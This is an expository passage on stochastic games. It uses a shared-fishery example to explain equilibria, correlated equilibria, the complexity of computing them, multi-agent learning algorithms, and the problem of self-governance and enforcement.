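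Now suppose both always restrain themselves. Then P = 3 + δP and D = δP, so P − D = 3. On a plentiful stock, restraint is best if 3δ/2 ≥ 1. On a depleted stock, restraint lowers the current payoff by 1 and guarantees recovery, so it is best if 3δ ≥ 1. The first condition is stricter, so always restraining is an equilibrium when δ is at least 2/3.

There is also a less obvious equilibrium, in which both boats restrain themselves on a plentiful stock and overfish a depleted one. Since a depleted stock would never recover, P − D is 2/(1 − δ), and restraint is best on a plentiful stock when δ is at least 1/2. The values in this table are for δ = 0.9:

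| Policy of both boats | Value, plentiful stock | Value, depleted stock | Equilibrium when |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Always overfish** | 11 | 10 | δ takes any value |
| **Always restrain** | 30 | 27 | δ ≥ 2/3 |
| **Restrain if plentiful, overfish if depleted** | 30 | 10 | δ ≥ 1/2 |

The third policy requires less patience than the second because, under it, a boat that overfishes a plentiful stock risks depleting it permanently. There are also mixed equilibria. In one, each boat restrains itself with probability 11/27 when the stock is plentiful and overfishes when it is depleted. This equilibrium is worth about 12.2 starting from a plentiful stock.

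So equilibrium alone does not determine the outcome. The fish, the boats and the payoffs are the same in every row of the table, and only the crews' expectations about how the stock will be treated later differ. A crew that expects both boats to overfish next season has little reason to leave fish in the water, since a plentiful stock is then worth only 1 more than a depleted one. If it expects restraint, the difference is 3, and the crew does better by conserving the stock.

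Although each season on a plentiful stock is a prisoner's dilemma, the choice between always restraining and always overfishing is a stag hunt. A boat does better to follow the same policy as the other, since it gets only about 15.5 by overfishing while the other restrains itself and about 1.8 by restraining itself while the other overfishes. A crew that had to commit to one policy for ever would do better to choose restraint if it thought the other crew was at least about 39 percent likely to do so. The crew could not derive that probability from the equilibrium conditions.

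Agents may not know one another's discount factors exactly. Neyman (2026) illustrates this problem in *Robust Optimization in Stochastic Games* with countries that limit their emissions. In the fishery, restraint can survive large errors about discount factors. Each boat's own discount factor has to meet the threshold, so boats with discount factors of 0.9 and 0.7 would both still restrain themselves.

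Other games are far more sensitive to the discount factor δ. *Hidden Stochastic Games and Limit Equilibrium Payoffs* (Renault and Ziliotto, 2018) gives an example in which the first agent can either take an average payoff of 1/2 and leave the second with nothing, or let play continue. If play continues, the second agent can also secure 1/2 for itself. If neither takes its exit, they have at most 1 per stage to share, so both will go on only if they expect exactly 1/2 each. The rules allow this even split only if the first agent takes everything for N stages, the second takes everything from then on, and δᴺ = 1/2. At δ = 0.9 no whole number N satisfies this, so the second agent gets nothing in the only equilibrium outcome. At δ ≈ 0.9057, N = 7 works, and 1/2 each becomes an equilibrium payoff.

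The policies in this example depend on the date. Renault and Ziliotto proved that the set of payoffs from stationary equilibria always converges as δ approaches 1, whereas the set of all equilibrium payoffs may not. This is a reason to study stationary equilibria, but restricting attention to them excludes any policy that punishes an agent for past actions that the state does not record.

### Correlated and coarse correlated equilibrium

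In a Nash equilibrium the agents randomize independently. They can sometimes do better if they act on a common source of randomness, as drivers do at a traffic light. The standard example is the game of chicken, in which two drivers head straight for each other:

| | Column swerves | Column goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| **Row swerves** | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| **Row goes straight** | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

The game has two pure-strategy equilibria, in each of which one driver swerves and the other goes straight. It also has a symmetric mixed equilibrium. If Column swerves with probability p, Row expects 6p + 2(1 − p) from swerving and 7p from going straight. These are equal at p = 2/3, so in the mixed equilibrium each driver swerves with probability 2/3 and has an expected payoff of 14/3.

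Suppose instead that a mediator picks one of the three cells without a crash, each with probability 1/3, and tells each driver only their own part. A driver told to go straight knows that the other was told to swerve, and gets 7 by obeying and 6 by disobeying. A driver told to swerve knows that the other is equally likely to swerve or go straight. Obeying gives (6 + 2)/2 = 4 on average, and disobeying gives 7/2 = 3.5. Both drivers therefore obey, and each expects (6 + 2 + 7)/3 = 5. The mediator can do slightly better by choosing "both swerve" half the time and each of the other two cells a quarter of the time. Each driver then expects 5.25, and a driver told to swerve is indifferent between obeying and disobeying.

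The mediator doesn't need the power to punish anyone, but it must keep each driver's instruction private from the other. If both drivers saw both instructions, each would go straight whenever both were told to swerve. With a public signal, they could only switch among the Nash equilibria, and the most they could both get is 4 2/3.

A correlated equilibrium is a probability distribution over joint actions. A joint action is drawn from the distribution, each agent is recommended its own part of it, and no agent gains by deviating after seeing its recommendation. In a coarse correlated equilibrium, each agent must decide whether to follow its recommendation before seeing it, and no agent gains by choosing its own action instead. Every Nash equilibrium is a correlated equilibrium, and every correlated equilibrium is a coarse correlated equilibrium.

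Correlated and coarse correlated equilibria coincide when each agent has only two actions, as in chicken. They differ in rock-paper-scissors, where a win scores 1, a loss −1 and a tie 0. Suppose a mediator picks rock, paper or scissors with equal probability and recommends the same choice to both players. If both follow the recommendation, they always tie and score 0. A player who opts out before seeing it also has an expected score of 0, because the opponent is equally likely to play each of the three, so this is a coarse correlated equilibrium. It is not a correlated equilibrium, because a player who is told to play rock knows that the opponent will also play rock, and can win with paper.

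Neyman distinguishes two of the ways the mediator can send signals in a stochastic game. It can send each agent a single private signal before play begins, which gives a correlated equilibrium of the whole game, or new private signals at every stage, which gives an extensive-form correlated equilibrium. The second kind avoids the open problem about undiscounted games, because every finite stochastic game, with any number of agents, has an approximate extensive-form correlated equilibrium over long horizons.

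The most compact kind of equilibrium uses a stationary rule that assigns each state a distribution over joint actions. Daskalakis, Golowich and Zhang (2022), in *The Complexity of Markov Equilibrium in Stochastic Games*, call such a rule a stationary Markov coarse correlated equilibrium if no agent gains by opting out at the start of the game and playing its own best policy while the others keep playing the actions the rule recommends.

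In the fishery, the timing of the signal matters. Suppose δ is 0.9 and the crews toss one coin before the first season. On heads they always restrain themselves, and on tails they always overfish. Both results are equilibria, so neither crew gains by ignoring the coin, and each expects 20.5. This arrangement is not a stationary rule, because the crews have to remember the toss. Now suppose they toss a new coin every season while the stock is plentiful, restraining themselves on heads and overfishing on tails, and always overfish once the stock is depleted. Each crew gets about 12.7 by following the coin. A crew that ignores the coin and restrains itself while the stock is plentiful gets about 13.1, so this rule is not even a coarse correlated equilibrium.

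### How hard equilibria are to compute

We solved the fishery by guessing policies and checking them. For a large game, we want an algorithm that finds an equilibrium in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than some power of the game's size. In a one-shot game, linear programming finds a correlated or coarse correlated equilibrium in polynomial time, because the conditions are linear inequalities in the probabilities of the joint actions. Nash equilibrium also requires the agents to randomize independently, so each joint probability must be a product of the agents' own probabilities, and the problem is no longer linear.

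Finding a Nash equilibrium is complete for PPAD, a class of problems that Christos Papadimitriou defined in 1994. The class is based on a search problem in a huge network of nodes joined by arrows. Each node has at most one arrow coming in and at most one going out, so the network consists of separate paths and loops. Given one node where a path starts, the task is to find another node where a path starts or ends. There must be one, because the path from the given node has to stop somewhere. A short program computes any node's neighbours, but there is no map of the whole network. If each node's label has 100 binary digits, there can be about 10³⁰ nodes, and following the path could take that many steps.

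A problem is in PPAD if a polynomial-time algorithm can translate it into this search, and it is PPAD-hard if such an algorithm can translate every problem in PPAD into it. A PPAD-complete problem is both. Approximating a Brouwer fixed point, the kind of point Nash used to prove that equilibria exist, is PPAD-complete. Computer scientists use PPAD here instead of NP because NP consists of yes-or-no questions, and the answer to "Is there an equilibrium?" is always yes. Nobody has found a polynomial-time algorithm for a PPAD-complete problem or proved that none exists.

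Finding a stationary Nash equilibrium of a stochastic game is PPAD-hard because, in a game with one state, the stationary equilibria are the Nash equilibria of the one-shot game, which are already PPAD-hard to find. It is more difficult to prove that the stochastic problem is no harder than the one-shot problem. *On the complexity of computing Markov perfect equilibrium in general-sum stochastic games* claimed a proof in 2021. Jin and colleagues could not verify one of its steps and gave their own proof, which covers approximate equilibria and assumes that δ is not too close to 1 relative to the size of the game.

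In games with no last stage, finding a stationary equilibrium remains PPAD-hard even when only one agent acts in each state, as two papers independently proved in 2022. Jin and colleagues' proof uses a number of agents that grows with the size of the game, while Daskalakis and colleagues needed only two agents and a discount factor of 1/2. A turn-based game with only one state is trivial, and one with a fixed last stage can be solved by working backwards.

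Both proofs build a game that imitates an electronic circuit. The probability that an agent takes a certain action is the signal on a wire, and payoffs force the signals to obey the circuit's gates. To copy a signal from one agent to another, for example, Jin and colleagues add a third agent that gains by moving play to whichever of the two takes the action more often. The copying agent loses when play moves to the original agent, so it raises its probability until the two match. An equilibrium of the game gives a consistent setting of the whole circuit, and finding such a setting is PPAD-hard.

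Coarse correlated equilibria are easier to compute than Nash equilibria in one-shot games, but these results imply that stationary ones are also PPAD-hard to find in stochastic games. If only one agent acts in each state, there are no simultaneous actions for a signal to coordinate, so a stationary coarse correlated equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium. Daskalakis and colleagues proved this hardness for approximations within some constant error when the equilibrium condition must hold from every state. If the condition has to hold only on average over the starting states, their proof requires the permitted error to shrink as the number of states grows, unless the unproven "PCP for PPAD" conjecture is true.

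Hansen and Nie gave an explicit value for the constant in turn-based games. With payoffs between 0 and 1, it is already PPAD-hard to find stationary policies from which no agent could gain more than about 0.0006 by changing policy. They also showed that finding an exact stationary equilibrium of a two-agent turn-based game is in PPAD, and that one with rational probabilities always exists if the numbers defining the game are rational. With three agents, the only stationary equilibrium may involve irrational probabilities.

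The 2022 proofs left open whether coarse correlated equilibria are hard to find in their own right, or only in games where they reduce to Nash equilibria. Farina, Kontogiannis and colleagues (2026) answered this in *The Complexity of Computing Coarse Correlated Equilibria in Markov Games* by studying games in which one agent controls all the transitions, as if only one boat were large enough to affect the stock. Both agents still affect the payoffs, and their actions can be truly correlated. Even in these games, finding a stationary coarse correlated equilibrium is PPAD-complete with two agents and two actions each. The problem becomes easy if the controlling agent has no effect on the payoffs.

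The difficulty largely disappears if the rule may depend on the date. Since payoffs in the distant future count for almost nothing, one can cut the game off after many stages, find a coarse correlated equilibrium for the last stage by linear programming, and work backwards one stage at a time. Garrido-Merchán points out that the agents need a shared source of randomness to carry out the resulting rule.

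In the fishery, this method finds the bad equilibrium. In the last season overfishing is strictly better in both states, so a plentiful stock is worth 2 and a depleted one 1. That difference of 1 is too small to justify restraint in the season before, so the boats overfish then too, the difference is again 1, and the same reasoning applies back to the first season. With a cutoff after 100 seasons and δ = 0.9, the boats overfish throughout and get almost exactly 11 each, although both would prefer 30. Setting the values at the cutoff to 30 and 27 would make restraint the better choice on a plentiful stock, but choosing those values means assuming the good outcome in advance.

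Looking for a good equilibrium directly is harder still. *Equilibria in Multiplayer Graph Games* (2026) considers whether a game has a Nash equilibrium that gives each agent a payoff within a specified range. For stochastic games in general, this question is undecidable (no algorithm can always answer it correctly), even if payoffs come only where play ends. For stationary policies in a discounted game, it reduces to a finite set of polynomial inequalities, and an algorithm can determine whether they have a solution, though perhaps very slowly.

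These results concern the worst case, and a particular game may be as easy to solve as the fishery. They also apply to agents that learn, because if some learning rule led agents to a stationary equilibrium in polynomial time in every game, we could use it to solve every problem in PPAD in polynomial time.

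## Whether learning agents reach an equilibrium

Learning agents begin without an equilibrium and change their policies as they receive rewards. Whether the policies ever stop changing, and whether they stop at an equilibrium, depends on both the learning rule and the game.

What counts as success for a learning rule depends on its purpose. Yoav Shoham, Rob Powers and Trond Grenager raised this issue in their 2007 paper *If multi-agent learning is the answer, what is the question?* A rule can be a way to compute an equilibrium, and it may then use every agent's payoffs, since only the result counts. It can describe how people or animals adapt, which researchers can check against real behaviour. Or it can be advice to a single agent, which is good only if that agent does well against the others it actually meets.

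*Independent Learning in Stochastic Games* (Ozdaglar, Sayin and Zhang, 2022) gives an example in which people's first choices differ from the equilibrium. Each student in a class picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average wins. In the only equilibrium, everyone picks 0. In experiments the average is around 30, so a student who works out the equilibrium and picks 0 loses to one who picks 20. If the class plays repeatedly and sees the results, the numbers move towards 0.

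### Nash-Q and correlated-Q

Minimax-Q, Littman's algorithm for zero-sum games, keeps an entry for every joint action and solves a matrix game in each state. Junling Hu and Michael Wellman extended this idea to other games in 1998 with Nash-Q. Each agent keeps a table for every agent, including itself. After joint action a in state s leads to state s′, it revises one entry in each table:

Qᵢ(s, a) ← (1 − α) · Qᵢ(s, a) + α · (rᵢ + δ · Nashᵢ(s′))

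Nashᵢ(s′) is agent i's payoff in a Nash equilibrium of the one-shot game whose payoffs are the table entries for s′. An agent has to observe the other agents' actions and rewards to maintain tables for them.

The one-shot game may have several equilibria, and the agents must all use the same one. Suppose δ is 0.9 in the two-boat fishery, and the tables hold the values of permanent restraint, which are 30 for a plentiful stock and 27 for a depleted one. On a depleted stock, each boat's entry is 27 if both restrain themselves and 25.3 if both overfish. If only one overfishes, its entry is 25.3 and the other's is 24.3. Both restraining and both overfishing are therefore equilibria. The values stay the same if both crews always select restraint, but the value of a depleted stock falls towards 10 if both always select overfishing. If they select different equilibria, their tables will hold values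 that their actual play will not produce.

Hu and Wellman's convergence proof avoids this problem with a strong assumption. Either every one-shot game that arises during learning must have an equilibrium that gives all agents their highest payoff in the game, or every such game must have an equilibrium in which no agent loses if others depart from it. The agents must also use that equilibrium in their updates.

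Correlated-Q, which Amy Greenwald and Keith Hall published in 2003, uses a correlated equilibrium in place of the Nash equilibrium. One version selects the correlated equilibrium with the highest total payoff. In the table above, that equilibrium is restraint when the stock is depleted.

Picking the best equilibrium in each state does not guarantee the best equilibrium of the whole game, though. If the tables start at zero and the crews update every entry in each round, the updates match those from working backwards from a fixed last season. Overfishing is strictly better in both states at every step, so each one-shot game has only one correlated equilibrium, and the crews end up always overfishing.

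Greenwald, Littman and Zinkevich (2005) report in *Multiagent Value Iteration in Markov Games* that Nash-Q and correlated-Q converged in experiments on a set of non-zero-sum test games. They also showed that this convergence does not extend to all games.

### A game in which action values are not enough

Nash-Q and correlated-Q are learning versions of value iteration, the method of repeated substitution that solves Markov decision processes and zero-sum games. *Cyclic Equilibria in Markov Games* (Zinkevich, Greenwald and Littman, 2005) constructs games in which every stationary equilibrium requires randomization and the existing forms of value iteration cannot find one.

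In one such game, agent 1 acts in state 1 and agent 2 acts in state 2. Whoever acts can keep play in the current state or send it to the other. The discount factor is 3/4.

| | Agent 1's reward | Agent 2's reward |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 keeps** | 1 | 0 |
| **Agent 1 sends** | 0 | 3 |
| **Agent 2 keeps** | 3 | 1 |
| **Agent 2 sends** | 0 | 0 |

If agent 2 always keeps, agent 1 should send, because it then collects 3 at every stage. But if agent 1 always sends, agent 2 should send play back, so that it can collect another 3. If agent 2 always sends, agent 1 gets nothing by sending and should keep. And if agent 1 always keeps, agent 2 should keep too, in which case agent 1 should send again.

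In the only stationary equilibrium, agent 1 sends with probability 2/3 and agent 2 with probability 5/12. Agent 1 randomizes only if its two actions are worth the same to it. Keeping forever is worth 1/(1 − 3/4) = 4, so agent 1's table must show 4 for both actions in state 1. Agent 1's table shows 7 for agent 2 keeping and 3 for agent 2 sending. Agent 2's table also shows 4 for each of its own actions.

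These numbers do not determine the probabilities. Suppose agent 1's reward rises from 0 to 0.25 when it sends and from 3 to 3.25 when agent 2 keeps. In the new equilibrium, agent 2 sends with probability 1/2, but every entry in both tables stays the same. An agent that knows only the tables cannot tell whether the right probability is 5/12 or 1/2.

Value iteration does no better if it always selects the action with the higher value. Starting from zero, both agents keep in the first round, only agent 1 sends in the second, both send in the third, only agent 2 sends in the fourth, and both keep again in the fifth. The process can't settle on one pair of actions, because no pair is an equilibrium. Zinkevich and colleagues proposed reading this output as a cyclic equilibrium, in which the agents rotate through a fixed sequence of policies. Such an equilibrium is not stationary, since the agents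 must keep track of their place in the sequence.

### Independent learners

An independent learner does not observe the other agents' actions. In independent Q-learning, each agent applies the ordinary single-agent update to its own actions and rewards. *Emergent Fast-Slow Dynamics in Multi-Agent Q-Learning for Networked Stochastic Games* (Geng, Barfuss and Chen, 2026) uses a common version in which an agent picks an action with probability proportional to exp(β · Q(s, a)). A larger β makes the agent favour the action with the highest Q-value more strongly.

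No general theorem guarantees that independent Q-learners converge. Geng and colleagues derived equations for how large populations of these learners behave when they play pairwise stochastic games with their neighbours on a network, and checked the equations against simulations. When the learning rate is small, the states reach a steady distribution long before the Q-values have changed much. The equations also correctly predicted that cooperation would emerge in some social dilemmas.

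*Satisficing Paths and Independent Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Stochastic Games* (Yongacoglu, Arslan and Yüksel, 2021) presents an algorithm for independent learners that reaches an approximate equilibrium with high probability if every agent in a symmetric game uses it. All agents hold their policies fixed for a long phase, so each faces a Markov decision process and can estimate how good its policy is. At the end of the phase, an agent whose policy is within ε of a best response keeps it, and any other agent may switch to a different policy, sometimes chosen at random.

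The fishery is symmetric, so the guarantee applies to it. But if both crews start by always overfishing, they are already playing best responses to each other, so neither will ever look for a better policy. Each will get 11 when it could have had 30.

### What uncoupled learning cannot do

Independent learners are uncoupled, meaning that no agent's learning rule depends on the other agents' payoff functions. This condition is natural when agents don't know each other's payoffs. *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium* (Hart and Mas-Colell, 2003) proves that no uncoupled dynamics are guaranteed to converge to a Nash equilibrium, even if the game has only one.

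The theorem concerns agents that repeatedly play a one-shot game in continuous time, each smoothly adjusting its mixed strategy. The adjustment depends on the agent's own payoffs and all the agents' current strategies, but not on past play, chance or the other agents' payoffs. The same rule must work in every game.

Matching pennies illustrates the difficulty, because each player's equilibrium probability of showing heads depends on the other player's payoffs. Row wins if the coins match, and Column wins if they differ. If a win is worth 1 and a loss −1, both players show heads with probability 1/2 in equilibrium. If Column instead wins 2 for showing tails against Row's heads, Row's probability falls to 2/5, the value that makes Column indifferent between heads and tails. Column's probability stays at 1/2 because Row's payoffs have not changed.

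Row's rule does not use Column's payoffs, so it must adjust in the same way in both games. A rule that converges to equilibrium must stop adjusting once it gets there. So when Column is at 1/2, Row's rule must leave Row's probability unchanged at 1/2 and at 2/5, and by the same argument at every value in between. The rule therefore does not correct a small change in Row's own probability. The same is true of Column, so both diagonal entries of the matrix that describes the dynamics near the equilibrium are zero. Their sum is the rate at which a small area of starting points grows, and convergence at a steady rate would require that area to shrink.

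The result depends on the assumptions, and agents can do better if they have some memory and experiment at random. In *Stochastic uncoupled dynamics and Nash equilibrium* (2006), Hart and Mas-Colell showed that remembering the last two periods is enough when the game has a pure Nash equilibrium, in which no agent randomizes. An agent repeats its action if no agent changed actions between the two periods and its own action was a best response to the others. Otherwise it chooses at random. Eventually the agents happen to play the same equilibrium twice in a row, and then they keep playing it. This could take a very long time with many agents and actions.

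### Fictitious play

Some uncoupled rules do converge in important classes of games. The oldest is fictitious play, which George Brown introduced in 1951. Each agent assumes that its opponent uses a fixed mixed strategy, estimates that strategy from the frequencies of the opponent's past actions, and plays a best response to the estimate. The assumption is false while both agents are learning, but in two-player zero-sum games the estimates converge to an equilibrium. They also converge when all agents have the same payoffs.

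Ozdaglar and colleagues describe a proof by Christopher Harris for the zero-sum case, which treats time as continuous. Let π₁ and π₂ be the current strategies, each of which moves steadily towards a best response to the other. Define the gap as the sum of what the two agents could gain by switching to best responses. Because their current payoffs cancel, this is

gap = max over a of r₁(a, π₂) + max over b of r₂(π₁, b)

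Suppose the current best responses are a* and b*. As π₁ moves towards a* and π₂ towards b*, the first term changes at the rate r₁(a*, b*) minus its current value, and the second at the rate r₂(a*, b*) minus its current value. Since r₁(a*, b*) and r₂(a*, b*) sum to zero, the gap shrinks at a rate equal to its own size. It therefore falls exponentially to zero, where neither agent can gain by switching.

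The cancellation fails when payoffs do not sum to zero, and Shapley published a game in 1964 in which fictitious play never converges. Stochastic games add another problem, because the payoffs in each state's matrix depend on the values of later states, which change as the agents learn. Ozdaglar and colleagues present learning rules in which agents revise these values much more slowly than their beliefs about the opponent, so each matrix is nearly fixed while the agents learn to play it. Ozdaglar and colleagues prove convergence for zero-sum stochastic games, even if the agents do not know the game is zero-sum. In the version that needs the least information, an agent does not observe its opponent's actions and may not know it has an opponent.

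### No-regret learning and V-learning

Agents can achieve more in general games if they aim for a coarse correlated equilibrium instead of a Nash equilibrium. An agent's regret after T rounds is how much more it would have earned by playing the best single action in every round, if the others had still played the same way. A no-regret algorithm makes the average regret per round go to zero, whatever the others do. One example is multiplicative weights, in which an agent plays each action with probability proportional to its weight. After every round, the agent multiplies each action's weight by a factor that increases with the action's payoff.

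If all agents use such algorithms, their history of play approaches a coarse correlated equilibrium. Suppose a mediator picks a past round at random and recommends the strategies that the agents used in it. An agent that opts out and plays one fixed action gains at most its average regret, which is close to zero. Anagnostides, Kalavasis and Sandholm (2024) note in *Barriers to Welfare Maximization with No-Regret Learning* that, with multiplicative weights, the number of rounds needed to bring this gain below ε grows only with the logarithm of the number of actions, divided by ε². The result concerns the average over rounds, so the agents' strategies may never settle.

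V-learning applies this idea to stochastic games that agents play in episodes of H steps. Each agent keeps a value V(s) for each state and step, with no entries for actions, and updates it much as in Q-learning:

V(s) ← (1 − α) · V(s) + α · (r + V(s′) + bonus)

The bonus is larger for states the agent has rarely visited, which encourages exploration. The agent has no action values to compare, so it uses a separate no-regret algorithm in each state to choose actions. *V-Learning* (2021) describes this as an adversarial bandit algorithm, which learns only from the results of the actions it takes and does not assume that their payoffs stay constant. It can therefore cope with other agents that are also learning.

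V-learning's main advantage is that it scales well to many agents. Mao and Başar (2021), in *Provably Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Decentralized General-Sum Markov Games*, proved that V-learners find a coarse correlated equilibrium to within ε in at most about H⁶SA/ε² episodes, where H is the number of steps per episode, S is the number of states and A is the size of the largest single agent's action set. Song, Mei and Bai (2021), in *When Can We Learn General-Sum Markov Games*, reduced H⁶ to H⁵. With ten agents who have five actions each, A is 5, whereas a table of joint actions would need 5¹⁰ entries per state, or nearly ten million. For Nash equilibria, the number of episodes needed in general grows exponentially with the number of agents, whatever the algorithm.

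The V-learning result is consistent with the hardness of finding stationary coarse correlated equilibria, because V-learning relies on a fixed last step and produces a rule that depends on the current step. The result also does not guarantee which equilibrium the learners will reach. In a fishery with a fixed last season, it is an equilibrium for everyone to overfish every season, so V-learners that ruin the stock would satisfy the theorem.

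### Reaching a good equilibrium

Where learners end up can depend on their initial beliefs. Suppose two crews play the whole fishery game repeatedly, each time with a fresh stock, and use fictitious play to choose between always restraining and always overfishing. Restraint is worth choosing only if the other crew is at least about 39 percent likely to do the same. If both crews start with an estimate of 30 percent, both overfish, each lowers its estimate after seeing the other overfish, and neither ever tries restraint.

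Anagnostides and colleagues asked how many rounds no-regret learners need to reach a coarse correlated equilibrium whose total payoff is close to the best possible. They studied one-shot games with two players and n actions each. After T rounds, the history of play is a mixture of T pairs of independent strategies. Finding a near-optimal equilibrium of this form is NP-hard unless T is roughly n or more. The proof is a reduction from the problem of finding the largest group of mutually connected points in a network, which is hard even to approximate.

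Computationally limited learners need about n rounds in the worst case to reach an error that shrinks as a power of 1/n. This barrier applies even if the players know the whole game and coordinate fully. Linear programming finds the best coarse correlated equilibrium in polynomial time, so the difficulty comes from having to build the equilibrium out of few rounds. The barrier matters little for games with a few actions.

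*Decentralized Optimal Equilibrium Learning in Stochastic Games via Single-bit Feedback* (Kiremitci, Donmez and Sayin, 2026) presents a procedure that searches for the best equilibrium in a stochastic game. Each agent observes the state and its own actions and rewards. In each phase, every agent picks a deterministic stationary policy uniformly at random, follows it long enough to estimate its own value and the value of its best response, and then broadcasts one bit.

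An agent broadcasts 0, for "discontent", if it could gain more than a set tolerance by switching policies. Otherwise it broadcasts 1, for "content", with a probability that rises with its value U. If the goal is to maximize the sum of values, this probability is ξ^(C − U), where ξ is a number between 0 and 1 that all agents share and C is at least as large as any possible value. Because the agents randomize independently, the probability that all of them broadcast 1 is the product of these terms, which depends only on the sum of their values. Each agent counts how often each of its policies led to all agents broadcasting 1, and finally commits to the policy with the highest count.

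Suppose, for example, that the fishery's stock starts out depleted, δ is 0.9, C is 27, ξ is 0.9, the tolerance is zero and the crews estimate values exactly. Each crew has four possible policies, which makes sixteen pairs. The pair in which both crews always restrain is an equilibrium worth 27 to each, so both signal 1 every time they try it. In the four other equilibria, both crews overfish the depleted stock and get 10 each. Each then signals 1 with probability 0.9¹⁷, or about 0.17, so both do so about once in 36 trials. In 1,600 phases, the crews would try permanent restraint about 100 times and record unanimous content each time. They would try the other four equilibria about 400 times in all and record unanimous content about 11 times.

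The theorem assumes that every agent follows the procedure, that there is a unique best equilibrium, and that the phases are long enough for accurate estimates. Uniqueness can fail in simple cases. If the fishery starts plentiful, four equilibria tie for best, because they differ only in what the crews would do after a depletion that never happens.

Under these assumptions, the expected total shortfall in welfare after T stages is at most

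C₁ + C₂ · log T + C₃ · ε · T

where the three C's are constants and ε is how often agents try random actions within a phase. The paper emphasizes the logarithmic term, but the last term grows in proportion to T unless ε is zero. Agents usually need some random actions to estimate their best responses.

Kiremitci and colleagues simulated games with three agents, three states and three actions. Each agent has 27 policies, so there are 19,683 combinations. The simulations ran for a million phases of 200 or 250 stages each, enough to try each combination about 50 times. Over those phases, the average welfare of the policies the agents would have committed to rose close to the optimum. With ten states instead of three, there would be about 2 × 10¹⁴ combinations, far too many for uniform search.

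### One agent that departs from the algorithm

Shah and Marden (2026), in *On the Fragility of Efficiency*, asked what happens if one agent does not follow the algorithm. They studied repeated one-shot games in which agents see only their own actions and payoffs and do not communicate. Their main test case is an existing algorithm that leads to the highest total payoff when everyone uses it. In this algorithm, a content agent nearly always repeats its action. If its payoff changes, it usually becomes discontent and tries actions at random until it becomes content again, which is more likely after a high payoff.

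In one prisoner's dilemma, each agent receives 0.5 if both cooperate and 0.2 if both defect, while a lone defector receives 0.8 and its partner receives 0. If both agents use the algorithm, they learn to cooperate. If Row is faulty and always cooperates, Column learns to defect, and their total payoff falls from 1 to 0.8. An agent that acts at random prevents the others from settling. Shah and Marden proved that no algorithm that uses the same limited information is robust to such agents in every game.

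A self-interested agent can also exploit the algorithm. Suppose Row follows it but replaces its payoffs of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 with 0.01, 0.02 and 0.9 before using them. The apparent total is now 0.52 for mutual cooperation and 0.9 when Row defects alone, so the algorithm leads to Row defecting alone. Row's real payoff rises from 0.5 to 0.8, and Column's falls to 0. The same trick works against any algorithm that uses only an agent's own actions and payoffs and maximizes the total in every game of a broad class, because such an algorithm runs just as it would if Row's altered payoffs were real.

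Shah and Marden suggest that communication may make learning more robust. Their theorems do not cover the single-bit procedure, in which agents communicate, but agents can manipulate that procedure in similar ways. Kiremitci and colleagues show that an agent that uses a smaller ξ than the others gives its own value more weight in the total that the group maximizes. An agent that always broadcasts 0 stops the others from counting any policy. But an honest agent broadcasts 0 whenever it could gain more than its tolerance by switching. In the prisoner's dilemma, an honest Column with a small tolerance would never signal that it was content while it cooperated and Row defected, so Row could not use false signals to make the group count that outcome.

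## The problem of self-governance stated in a stochastic game

Both crews in the fishery would gain if they always restrained themselves, and at a discount factor of 0.9 neither could then do better by overfishing. That does not explain how they would agree on restraint or who would enforce it. People who share real fisheries, forests and irrigation canals have the same problem, and the study of how they deal with it gave self-governance its present meaning.

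### What self-governance means

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied common-pool resources, which many people can use but where whatever one person takes is unavailable to the others. Ostrom (2000), in *Reformulating the Commons*, describes groups that manage such resources themselves. In these groups, most people affected by the rules can help change them, monitors are users of the resource or answer to its users, and outside authorities do not overrule the group. Tarko, in *Self-Governance As Co-Production of Rules*, defines self-governance more broadly, as a community's capacity to live under rules it chooses and to produce results that most members find desirable. Tarko takes up the political theorist Robert Dahl's puzzle of how people can govern themselves when they must all obey the decisions they make together.

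Some self-governed systems have lasted for centuries, while others have failed or never formed. What Ostrom calls the conventional theory of the commons implies that such systems cannot exist, because it assumes that users act separately, care only about short-term profit and never try to change the rules. If they did try, they would face two more dilemmas. Rules that limit fishing benefit every crew, including one that did nothing to create them, so each crew would rather leave the work to others. Monitoring and punishment also benefit everyone, but the burden falls on whoever carries them out. Under the theory, people who cannot prevent overuse should not be able to solve these two dilemmas either.

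### Who guards the guardians

The economist Leonid Hurwicz, a founder of the theory of designing rules for self-interested people, devoted his Nobel lecture to enforcement. Its title, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?* (Hurwicz, 2007), comes from the Roman poet Juvenal, who thought it useless to put wives under guard because nobody could trust the guards. No finite number of guards is enough if every guard needs another guard.

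Hurwicz distinguishes the legal game, which contains only the moves the rules allow, from the true game, which contains every move people can actually make. An equilibrium of the legal game can still collapse because someone gains by an illegal move, so Hurwicz denied that Nash equilibria are self-enforcing. His objection does not apply to an equilibrium of the true game, in which no agent gains by any move open to it, legal or not. A stochastic game meant to represent self-governance must therefore include bribery and theft among the actions, and the enforcers among the agents.

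Suppose the crews' discount factor is 0.6, and a crew can raise its value from 7.5 to 7.6 by departing from mutual restraint for one season. A warden who fines every overfisher 0.2 removes the temptation, since overfishing then yields only 7.4. But the crew can bribe the warden with 0.05 not to impose the fine and still get 7.55. A warden with nothing to lose will accept, so restraint is not an equilibrium of the game that includes the warden.

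*Fundamental theory of institutions* (Myerson, 2009) discusses a remedy that Gary Becker and George Stigler proposed in 1974. Officials must expect rewards that they would lose if caught, worth at least the profit from abuse divided by the chance of detection. If a bribe brings the warden a profit of 0.05 and the crews would discover it one time in ten, keeping the job must be worth at least 0.05/0.1, or 0.5, more to the warden than losing it. The crews are then tempted to accuse an honest warden and keep the money, so their conduct as employers must also be part of the equilibrium.

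Hurwicz thought the chain of guards could still end. In his simplest example, three guards stand in a circle and each watches the next. The chain can also end with voters, who can dismiss officials who tolerate corruption below them, or with officials who prefer to be honest. Myerson adds that whoever watches a guard in a circle must also judge how well that guard watched the next one, so the members must jointly judge one another's conduct. In a stochastic game, a circle is a finite set of agents, with no one outside it, whose policies are all best responses to one another.

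### A working definition

We can combine these ideas with what is known about learning agents into a working definition. In a stochastic game that no outsider can alter, the problem of self-governance is to find policies that

1. are self-enforcing, given what the agents know;
2. give each agent more than it gets in the default equilibrium;
3. are within reach of agents who learn;
4. survive errors, newcomers and changes of state.

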